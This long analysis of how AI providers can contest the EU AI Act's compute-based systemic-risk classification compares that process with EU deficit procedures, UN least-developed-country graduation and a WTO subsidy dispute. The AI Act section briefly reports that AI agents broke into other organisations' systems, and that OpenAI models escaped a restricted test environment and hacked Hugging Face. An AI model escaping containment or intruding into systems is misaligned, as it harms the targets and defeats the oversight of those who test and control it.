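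A 150-fold rise in task length also doesn't mean that models become 150 times more capable or more dangerous. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how many times better it is. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. The tasks are also a narrow sample, since the benchmark measures software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, although people often cite it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of human knowledge work. And a 50% success rate is weak evidence of whether anyone can rely on a model.

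The conclusion about disputes depends only on the weaker claim that the best models at the end of a case will be far ahead of those at the beginning. The disputed model doesn't improve during the case, but its provider will probably have replaced it by the time the court rules. If a lawsuit suspended the duties, the provider could lose in court and still have avoided them for the model's whole commercial life. It could then sue again over the next model.

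Denying a suspension has the reverse problem. Suppose a model is in use for 24 months and the court takes 26 months to rule. A provider with a 90% chance of winning would spend €2 million to escape duties that would no longer matter by the time of the ruling, and would have to hope for damages. Slow courts therefore make the decision on suspension nearly decisive for AI, because whichever side has to wait loses most of what it was fighting for. Only a much faster procedure can fix this for both sides.

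### Duties that cannot be undone

The case for denying suspension rests on the assumption that a company that wins can recover from having complied. This is roughly true of some duties. A platform that had to offer recommendations without profiling can remove the option, and a court could order the EU to repay the cost of an audit. In Amazon's case, the Vice-President acknowledged that compensation after an annulment is "necessarily uncertain", but held that this uncertainty doesn't make a loss irreparable.

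Disclosure is harder to reverse. Both judges in Amazon's case accepted that an annulment could not make published information secret again. The same would apply to an AI developer that had to reveal its training methods, or to a state that had to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre also used for military work. For a state, the secrets may matter more than any amount of compensation, so a financial argument like the one that advertising is only 7% of Amazon's revenue would carry little weight.

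One way to weigh these risks is to suspend a duty only if

**p × H > (1 − p) × D**

where p is again the company's chance of winning, H is the harm it would suffer from a duty that turns out to be unlawful, and D is the harm to the public from delaying a duty that turns out to be lawful. With a 10% chance of winning, H must be more than nine times D. With an even chance, it only has to be larger. EU judges don't calculate this, but their three conditions cover the same ground. The prima facie case is a crude test of p, urgency concerns H, and the balance of interests compares H with D.

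Under the formula, it also makes sense to decide on each duty separately, as the General Court did in September 2023. Compiling the repository took Amazon some work but revealed nothing, so H was small. Publishing it was irreversible. By suspending only publication, the court protected the secrets and gave Amazon little reason to prolong the case, since it still had to do most of the work. The DMA's profiling audit is divided in a similar way, with the regulator receiving the full description and the public seeing only an overview.

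This solution works less well when the regulator itself should not see the information, as a state might say of foreign inspectors. Nor does it settle cases where D is also irreversible. Delaying an advertising repository leaves the public less informed for a while, but delaying a safety duty for a dangerous AI model could lead to an accident or theft of the model, which no later judgment could undo.

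## The AI Act's procedure for models above the compute threshold

Under the AI Act, a provider that contests the classification of its model must still comply with the stricter duties while the Commission examines its arguments.

### Classification without a decision

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 51 and the procedure in Article 52 unchanged.

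An AI model enters the stricter tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whereas a company becomes a gatekeeper under the DMA only when the Commission designates it. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

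The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 112*, providers allocate computing power in advance and so can know early whether a model will cross the threshold. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to add after release.

The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider's notice to the Commission must state it to two significant figures and explain the method. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, since later training can push the total over the threshold.

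### How to count training compute

The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
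| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges into the new one or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose abilities the provider transfers to the new one (distillation) |
| | Failed experiments, and helper models such as those that score answers during training |

The exemption for distillation leaves a significant gap. A provider could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, then distil it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold but is nearly as capable. The Commission would then have to assess the smaller model individually to designate it.

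Providers can estimate compute from their hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed actually used. For many large language models they can instead use

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

where P is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data.

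The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the model is above the threshold.

### What a rebuttal can argue

The rebuttal that a provider files with its notice must be based on the model's "specific characteristics", and the Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider.

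A provider's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them cannot present it. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, measured or forecast, and strongly advises providers to add anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its architecture, training data and the tools it will use. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

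The standard for "high-impact" rises as the most advanced models improve. A score that would have put a model among the best in 2024 could help its provider show in 2026 that the model no longer meets the standard.

A provider can also admit that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risk. This is much harder to argue because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, just as the warehouse owner can't escape the sprinkler rule by having already installed sprinklers. The provider could perhaps argue that few people will use the model, but the definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to public health or security, which a handful of users might cause.

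Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the model leaves the stricter tier on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information it gave turns out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

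Until the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking, even if its case is strong. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The DMA is more lenient because a company files its rebuttal before it has any duties, and then has six months after designation to comply.

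Early notice may soften the effect. Under the guidelines, the stricter duties start when the model meets the condition in Article 51, which could be months after the provider announces its plans. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal before training reaches 10^25 FLOP, the provider may never have to comply with them.

### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

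But some of the training data is synthetic. The company generates 4 trillion tokens with an older model of the same size and keeps only the best tenth. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so this adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.12 × 10^25, which the company reports as 1.1 × 10^25. If the discarded tokens did not count, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the company would not have to notify.

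The company argues that its model will be well behind the frontier. It hasn't trained the model yet, so it forecasts the model's performance by training several small versions, measuring how their scores improve with more compute, and extrapolating. Suppose it forecasts a time horizon of two hours. METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so at the current rate of growth the company's model would be more than a year behind them. The company would also use far less compute than the developers of the largest models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times as much as the company would use.

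The Commission would have reasons to be sceptical of the forecast. The company benefits from a low one and might test its models without the tools customers will use or leave out training it plans for later. A model could also be mediocre at the software tasks used to measure the time horizon but match the best models in virology, and the Act doesn't specify whether matching them in one field is enough.

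A good rebuttal would cover several risky fields, include results from tests where the model can use tools, and preferably use an outside tester. With evidence like that, the company should win, because its model would be only slightly above the threshold and far below the capability level the threshold is meant to identify. The weakest part is the forecast of the finished model's capabilities, because the company has to file its rebuttal with the notice, before it can measure that model.

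### How much of the ByteDance judgment carries over

The AI Act's rebuttal clause closely resembles Article 3(5) of the DMA, but the procedures around them differ.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must submit | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments that, exceptionally, it does not meet a requirement for gatekeepers | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk |
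| When | With the notification | With the notification |
| When the Commission can reject them | If they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption | If they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated that there is no systemic risk |
| Longer inquiry | Market investigation | None |
| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days | None |

The General Court based its "high degree of plausibility" standard for the DMA on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", but the Commission's guidelines add "manifestly". Under them, the Commission considers whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission evidently wants a standard like the DMA's.

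The standard in the Commission's guidelines could help providers. Under the DMA, a company that meets that standard gets only an investigation. The AI Act has no such stage, so under the guidelines the same showing seems to be enough for the rebuttal to succeed. But the Act requires the provider to "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, which sounds harder, and a court could insist on that. A provider might try to hold the Commission to its guidelines, as MetLife did with its regulator, but guidelines cannot change the law.

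Two of the General Court's other interpretations should carry over easily to the AI Act. The first is that arguments must relate directly to the presumption, whether or not they include figures, so a provider could cite its model's architecture but not its contribution to European competitiveness. The second is that the provider has a right to be heard, which the Commission already accepts.

The ban on later evidence is less certain to apply under the AI Act, because the court justified it partly by the DMA's short deadline, which Article 52 lacks. A provider that notifies before training also cannot have measured its finished model, so it would be hard to justify refusing those measurements when the provider submits them in reply to the draft decision.

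The Marketplace judgment, which required the Commission to use the facts on the day of its decision, could also change which models are used for comparison. The AI guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". If the Marketplace reasoning applies, the Commission would instead have to use the most advanced ones at the time of its decision. If it took six months to decide, the best models' time horizon would roughly triple at the current rate of doubling every 3.6 months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), and a model that was near the frontier at notification could be clearly behind it.

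### Which designations can be reassessed

Under Article 52(5), a provider can request a reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4), on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

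These limits prevent a provider from filing the same request every few weeks. But the waiting period restarts only after a reassessment. If the Commission declines to carry one out, Article 52 requires no further wait, though the provider still needs new reasons.

The right does not cover a model that is in the stricter tier because of its compute, whether the provider filed no rebuttal or filed one that the Commission rejected. It also does not cover a model that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because the provider failed to notify the Commission.

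Article 52 contains no procedure for a provider to argue that a model classified under the compute threshold no longer has high-impact capabilities and so no longer meets the condition in Article 51. This is odd, because a model can easily stay in use after the reason for its classification has stopped applying. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is far from that now. An action for annulment wouldn't help the provider much, since the General Court considers only the facts on the day of the decision.

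The legislature may have expected the Commission to solve this problem by raising the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might exceed it. The list stops in mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. Only nine of the 33 estimates are high-precision. Epoch AI inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a model is just above or below the threshold, and the Commission depends heavily on providers' notices.

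Six of the models, including Mistral Large, have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the one in the example. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or raise such thresholds over time.

If the threshold stays where it is, most models above it will be well behind the frontier, and their providers could all contest designation on that ground, even though the Act treats such challenges as exceptional. The General Court was suspicious of such widely available arguments in ByteDance's case, where it rejected evidence that would have excused nearly every social network. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a court could hardly dismiss the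 argument just because many providers can make it.

### Rebuttals and enforcement so far

There is no public record of any provider contesting the presumption. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but no list appears to have been published. Even a complete list would not show successful rebuttals, because it would omit the models concerned. Some providers may therefore have filed rebuttals that were never made public.

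Providers also have reasons not to attempt a rebuttal. Those with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this probably covers most of the borderline models on Epoch AI's list. To succeed, a provider would also have to prove that its product is much worse than its competitors'.

The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is the higher of the two amounts.

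So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents some of the providers. The requests dealt with safety and copyright, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) and other reports.

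The Commission sharpened its tone after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fine or recall appears to have followed.

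In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that it was unclear how far the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. This exemption fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to manage a model's risks from the start of its main training run.

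Uuk also cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. They could probably handle a few rebuttals, but perhaps not dozens a year on top of their other work. Since Article 52 sets no deadline, any backlog would burden the providers, who have to comply while they wait.

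## States contesting numerical classifications before political bodies

States that agree to classify one another by numbers often keep the final decision for themselves, whereas judges eventually decide a company's dispute over its designation. Two examples are the EU's procedure for excessive budget deficits and the United Nations' list of least developed countries. In both, governments have postponed the consequences of crossing a threshold without seriously disputing the figures.

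### When is a deficit excessive?

The EU treaties set thresholds of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) for a government's yearly deficit and 60% for its total debt. A state above either threshold may enter the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission investigates and makes recommendations, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, makes the decisions. It tells the state to reduce its deficit and can eventually fine it.

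Under Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a deficit above 3% of GDP does not count as excessive if it has fallen substantially and continuously to a level close to 3%, or if the excess is exceptional and temporary and the deficit stays close to 3%. A government with a 3.4% deficit in a severe recession might qualify for the second exception, but a 6% deficit would be too far above the threshold, however severe the recession.

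EU rules allow government debt above 60% of GDP if it is falling towards that level fast enough. The EU adopted a numerical benchmark for the pace in 2011, but *Council Regulation (EU) No 1177/2011* states that missing the benchmark should not be enough to establish an excessive deficit. According to a draft from the Council of the European Union, debt cases under the 2024 reform focus on whether a state has departed from the spending path set for it.

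The Commission must also consider all other relevant factors, such as public investment. If a state's debt is above 60%, these factors can excuse its deficit only if the deficit is close to 3% and temporary.

These excuses serve the same purpose as a rebuttal, but unlike a company under the DMA, the state doesn't bear the burden of proof. The Commission has to examine the relevant factors in its own report, the state may submit observations, and the Council then makes "an overall assessment".

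Bulgaria's deficit was 3.5% of GDP in 2025, above the 3% limit, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026). A special clause for defence spending excused the excess that year, but not the 4.1% deficit that the European Commission forecast for 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* reports that five states had exceeded the limit or planned to, and that the Commission proposed a procedure only for Bulgaria.

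### The failed votes of November 2003

The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June, and gave each country four months to act. In the autumn, the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It asked the Council to confirm this and to give both countries formal notice, the last step before sanctions. The notices would have required them to end their excessive deficits by 2005 and to cut their deficits, adjusted for the state of the economy, by 1% of GDP in France and 0.8% in Germany in 2004.

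The ministers voted on 25 November 2003. Each decision needed two thirds of the weighted votes, not counting those of the state concerned. France and Germany could therefore vote on each other's cases. Only countries using the euro could vote on the formal notices. The 11 euro countries other than France then had 60 votes, so a notice to France needed 40 votes, and 21 could block it. Germany and Italy had ten each, so they needed only one more country to block the notice. None of the Commission's four proposals won the required majority.

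The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures. They accepted promises from France and Germany to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005, a year later than the Council had originally required of France.

### What the court could not annul

The Commission sued in January 2004, and the European Court of Justice decided the case, *Commission v Council*, that July. The Commission argued that the Council, by refusing to find that the two countries had failed to act, had implicitly decided that they had acted. The court held that there was no such decision to annul, because a Council decision exists only if the required majority adopts it, and no rule turned the Council's silence into a decision after a certain time.

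The procedure's deadlines didn't help the Commission either. The court held that the Council could still adopt the decisions after the deadlines had passed, because otherwise the procedure might have to start again, which would defeat their purpose. This is sensible, but it means that a deadline cannot force a reluctant body to decide if missing it has no consequence.

The court annulled the Council's conclusions for two reasons. First, the rules allow abeyance only when a state complies with the Council's recommendations or notice, but the Council had made it depend on the two countries' own promises. Second, the Council had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, and had let only euro countries vote on the change.

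The ministers therefore could not formally suspend the procedure, but the court accepted that a failed vote leaves it "de facto" in abeyance. It pointed out that the Commission can bring a separate action against the Council for failure to act, but left open whether such an action could force the Council to give notice. Daniel Gros, director of a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

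The day after the judgment, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on France and Germany until the autumn (King, 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*). In December it concluded that no further steps were necessary. The Council closed both procedures in 2007 without fining either country.

The extra year was probably reasonable, since the economy had done worse than forecast and the Commission did not contest the economic case for more time. The problem was that France and Germany got it by finding enough allies to block the vote, which a small country with an equally good case might not have been able to do.

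### The reverse voting rule

The EU tightened the procedure in 2011, during the euro debt crisis. The reform included a reverse voting rule, under which a sanction proposed by the Commission stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it, according to a European Parliament summary. Under the 2003 voting weights, opponents of a sanction against France would have needed 40 votes to stop it instead of 21.

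The reverse voting rule has a limited scope. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) calls for reverse voting on "decisions on sanctions", and the regulation applies only to countries that use the euro. The table shows how the rule fits into the procedure.

| Council decision | Voting rule |
|---|---|
| The state has an excessive deficit | Ordinary: needs a qualified majority in favour |
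| Recommendations on what the state must do, with a deadline | Ordinary |
| The state has taken no effective action | Ordinary |
| Formal notice to take particular measures (euro countries only) | Ordinary |
| Treaty sanctions for ignoring the notice (euro countries only) | Ordinary |
| Deposit or fine under the 2011 regulation, following the first or third decision (euro countries only) | Reverse: stands unless a qualified majority rejects it |

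Ministers must find, by an ordinary vote, that a state took no effective action before the Commission can propose a fine on that ground. This was one of the votes that failed in 2003, so the reverse voting rule would not have led to a fine for France or Germany.

A separate fiscal treaty of 2012 partly fills this gap. Its euro members promised to support the Commission's proposals at the earlier steps too, unless a qualified majority of them is opposed. But the promise covers only breaches of the deficit threshold, not the debt threshold, and it doesn't change the Council's voting rules, so a minister's vote is valid even if it breaks the promise.

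In a case against Bulgaria, the other 20 euro countries vote. A finding that Bulgaria has taken no effective action needs the support of 11 of them, representing at least 65% of the voting countries' population. Rejecting a fine under the 2011 regulation takes 15 countries with the same share of the population, so any six can keep a fine in place. But the finding must come first, and Germany, France and any third country can block it, because Germany and France alone have over 40% of the population.

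### Why no fines followed

Reverse voting made the Commission's decision on whether to propose sanctions more important. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that the 2011 reform had increased the Commission's role, but that the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions".

The clearest example came in 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action. The finding required the Commission to propose a fine, and it proposed a fine of zero. The ministers did not reject the proposal, so the reverse voting rule worked as designed but resulted in no punishment for either country.

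The Commission thought the size of the fines was part of the problem. Under the 2011 rules, a euro country could owe 0.2% of GDP for failing to follow the Council's first recommendations, and up to 0.5% if it persisted. For an economy of €100 billion, the smaller fine would take €200 million from a government already short of money. The 2024 reform replaced the higher fine with one of up to 0.05% that can grow every six months, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. In 2025 the Commission also proposed reducing the 0.2% fine and abolishing the deposit that could come before it.

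### Abeyance and escalation in 2026

In November 2025, nine countries were in an excessive deficit procedure, and all nine procedures were in abeyance. The European Commission said this meant no further steps for now, although the procedures remained open and the Council's recommendations still applied. A year later, eight out of ten procedures were in abeyance, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). Unlike in 2003, the procedures were in abeyance because the Commission considered the countries to be complying.

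A country can stay well above the deficit threshold for years, however, if it follows the agreed spending path. Belgium's government spending was due to grow by 2.2% in 2026, below its limit of 2.5%, so the Commission did not escalate its case. Yet the Commission forecast that without policy changes Belgium would have a deficit of 5.7% of GDP in 2028, tied with France for the highest in the euro area. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reports both figures.

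The two exceptions were Hungary and Bulgaria. Hungary's spending grew by 9.4% in 2025, and the excess over its limit equaled 2% of GDP, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). The Commission expected the excess to reach 3% in 2026. It asked the Council to find that neither country had taken effective action. Hungary does not use the euro, so the fines in the 2011 regulation do not apply to it.

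Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026 and could be the first euro country to pay a fine for an excessive deficit. The Council opened the procedure in July (dpa-AFX, *EU-Finanzminister billigen Defizitverfahren gegen Bulgarien*, 2026), and the Commission announced on 24 November that it would seek a fine. According to 李's Xinhua report *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (2026), the maximum fine is 0.02% of GDP, and the Council can add to it every six months until it finds that Bulgaria has acted. The ministers had not yet voted at the end of November.

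Prime Minister Roumen Radev called the European Commission's proposal to fine Bulgaria over its excessive deficit unfair (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026). He said his government took office in May, after an April election, and had a budget only at the end of July. He also said Bulgaria was reducing its deficit faster than any other country, while some others with excessive deficits were not reducing theirs at all. The government plans to cut the deficit from about 5% of GDP in 2026 to 4.2% in 2027.

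The late budget fairly explains some of the delay, but a fine for 2026 cannot depend mainly on promises for 2027. Radev's comparison with other countries is stronger if fairness means treating equal deficits equally. But at this stage the procedure measures whether a country kept to its recommended path, as Belgium did.

Radev also noted that the old fines were over ten times larger and that the EU never imposed them. He called the new one "symbolic" in financial terms, though damaging to Bulgaria's reputation. This supports the Commission's view that smaller fines are easier to propose. But a single case against a country with few votes doesn't show that the Commission would do the same to France or Germany.

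### How countries leave the UN list

The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, whose members get benefits such as duty-free access to foreign markets and extra development aid. Leaving the list is known as graduation. It depends on three criteria, for which the UN's 2024 review used these thresholds:

- Average national income of at least $1,306 per person.
- A score of at least 66 out of 100 on an index of health and education.
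- A score of 32 or less on an index of economic and environmental vulnerability.

A country normally qualifies if it meets two of the three criteria at two consecutive reviews, three years apart. The second review protects countries from losing their benefits after a brief boom, for example in oil prices. A country can also qualify on income alone if its income is far above the threshold.

The Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 independent experts, carries out the reviews. After a country first meets the criteria at a review, UN bodies assess how vulnerable it still is and what it would lose by graduating, and its government can comment in writing and in person. The committee then decides whether to recommend graduation, and it can wait even if the country meets the criteria. Nepal had met the criteria at two reviews by 2018, but the committee postponed its recommendation until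 2021.

The recommendation goes to the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 member states, for endorsement. The General Assembly, in which all UN members vote, then takes note of it. This starts a preparatory period, usually of three years, in which the country can negotiate new trade terms. When the period ends, the country leaves the list without a further decision.

A country stays on the list if governments do nothing before the General Assembly acts, but afterwards it leaves on the set date unless they adopt a new resolution. The committee recommended Tuvalu's graduation in 2012, but the Economic and Social Council repeatedly postponed its decision, so Tuvalu was still on the list at the end of 2024.

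### Deferrals after disasters

The General Assembly took note of the recommendation for the Maldives on 20 December 2004. Six days later, the Indian Ocean tsunami caused damage there worth more than half of the country's annual GDP. In 2005, the Assembly delayed the start of the preparatory period until 2008. The table compares this with later deferrals.

| Country | Earlier date | New date | Main reason |
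|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | December 2007 | January 2011 | Tsunami, December 2004 |
| Samoa | December 2010 | January 2014 | Tsunami, September 2009 |
| Vanuatu | December 2017 | December 2020 | Cyclone Pam, March 2015 |
| Bangladesh | November 2026 | November 2029 | Economic uncertainty and external shocks |

The first three deferrals were easy to justify because, in each case, a disaster that the country could not have caused struck after the graduation decision and did obvious damage. Each deferral set a new graduation date about three years later, and each country graduated on that date. The delays did not become permanent, because a country would have needed another resolution to extend its deferral.

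### Bangladesh's second extension

Bangladesh first met the criteria in 2018 and met them again in 2021. With the usual three years of preparation, it would have graduated in 2024. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the General Assembly gave it five years, which moved the date to 24 November 2026.

In 2026 Bangladesh's government asked for another three years before graduating from least developed country (LDC) status. The committee found that the country was well above the thresholds for all three criteria and had a very low risk of falling back, Xinhua reported in June (*Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation*). This finding seemed to undermine the request, but the committee still recommended the extension, according to The Daily Star (*UN body refers Bangladesh's 3-year LDC extension request to General Assembly*). The Economic and Social Council backed it in July, according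 to BSS (*ECOSOC backs Bangladesh's request for LDC graduation extension*, 2026).

At the end of October, less than four weeks before Bangladesh was due to graduate, the General Assembly postponed the country's graduation to 24 November 2029. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) cites economic uncertainties, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities as the reasons. Nepal received the same extension. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

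This deferral is harder to justify than the earlier ones. Bangladesh will have had eight years to prepare instead of three, although it met the criteria throughout. The best argument for it is that the thresholds measure development, not readiness to lose trade benefits. A country can be rich enough to graduate and still need time to replace duty-free access to Europe, especially if a crisis has interrupted its preparations. But uncertainty in the world economy is a weaker reason for deferral than the recent loss of half a year's GDP, because almost any country could cite it.

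The unanimous vote suggests that requiring a new resolution is a weak safeguard when no country has much reason to object. Each importing country loses only a little customs revenue, and other countries on the list may later want an extension themselves.

### Comparing the delays

| | EU excessive deficit procedure | Graduation from the UN list |
|---|---|---|
| If governments take no decision | The state avoids the next step | The country stays on the list, or leaves if the Assembly has already set a date |
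| What governments delayed | Formal notice and sanctions | Loss of trade and aid benefits |
| How long | A year more for France to correct its deficit; sanctions never came | About three years after disasters; five in total for Bangladesh |
| Was it justified? | Probably on economic grounds, but the Council broke its own procedure | Clearly after the disasters, less so for Bangladesh |

The fixed date seems to have limited delay more than the EU's reverse voting rule has. It applies to the classification itself, so a country leaves the list unless governments intervene. The EU's rule applies only to a later sanction, and only if other bodies have already agreed to take the process that far. But a fixed date holds only if governments are willing to keep it, and Bangladesh had its date moved by three years after one persuasive request.

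Delay would also have different consequences under an AI treaty than in these cases. Graduation takes benefits away, so postponing it lets a country keep advantages it may no longer need. A higher AI tier would add duties, and postponing those could leave a large concentration of computing power without inspections or safeguards. Developers replace AI models so quickly that a three-year delay like the one for the Maldives could outlast the generation of models the duties were meant to control.

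Unlike the countries that voted for Bangladesh's extension, a state's rivals would have a strong reason to oppose delaying its reclassification. But several states close to the same threshold could protect one another, and the 2003 votes show that a large state may need few allies.

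## States contesting numerical classifications before legal bodies

France and Germany won in 2003 by finding allies for a vote, but a state that disputes a numerical classification before judges or legal experts can't do that. It can still gain time with an appeal that suspends the ruling. India appealed against a World Trade Organization ruling in 2019, and the ruling never took effect. Croatia appealed in 2010 against a decision under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, but remained under sanctions until it gave in.

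### The $1,000 threshold

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans export subsidies, meaning payments or tax breaks that a company gets only if it exports. The ban does not apply to countries that the UN classifies as least developed. The agreement also names 20 other countries, including India, that are exempt until their gross national product (GNP) reaches $1,000 per person.

According to the WTO panel report on India's case, *India* (2019), ministers agreed in 2001 that a country must exceed the threshold for three consecutive years, measured in constant 1990 dollars to remove the effect of inflation. The WTO's staff publish the figures annually, and those published in July 2017 showed that India had been above the threshold from 2013 to 2015.

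India accepted these figures and agreed that it had "graduated" from the list. Eight months later, the United States began a dispute over five Indian schemes, one of which gave exporters credits worth 2–5% of the value of their exports. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) links India's graduation to the American decision to bring the case.

### India's claim to eight more years

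India argued that it still had time to phase out its subsidies. The WTO's subsidies agreement had exempted other developing countries for eight years "from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement", which was 1 January 1995. It also provides that a listed country that crosses the $1,000 threshold becomes subject to the same provisions as those countries. India therefore claimed its own eight years, from 2017 to 2025. The United States replied that the period had ended for everyone on 1 January 2003.

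India's best argument was that it would be unfair to give a poorer country that crossed the $1,000 threshold later no time to adjust, when developing countries already above it in 1995 had eight years. Egypt and Sri Lanka supported India. Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan and Thailand thought the text clearly ruled out India's reading.

The panel rejected India's claim on 31 October 2019. It held that the reference to the eight-year provision made that provision apply to India but did not change the provision's dates. India had also been exempt for 22 years, compared with eight for the richer countries, and had no duty to reduce its subsidies during that time. It could probably have anticipated graduation, which requires three years above the threshold.

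India also pointed to a rule that gives listed countries eight years to end subsidies for a product once they become competitive at exporting it. India argued that it would be odd to allow eight years for its strongest products and none for the rest. The panel answered that this rule applies only while a country is on the list, so India had lost that period too.

In 2011, India and four other countries proposed an amendment under which the eight years would start at graduation, but the WTO's members never adopted it. The panel said such a proposal is evidence only of what its sponsors wanted. The proposal is still awkward for India, because states don't often ask to add a rule they think the treaty already contains.

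Regulating for Globalization's *Developing countries and export subsidies* (2019) calls the wording on the phase-out "less than clear". The panel's reading seems right, since the agreement gives a starting date and does not mention the one India argued for. But the result is harsh for countries that graduate late. The UN's list of least developed countries avoids this problem by starting the preparatory period only after the decision that a country should graduate.

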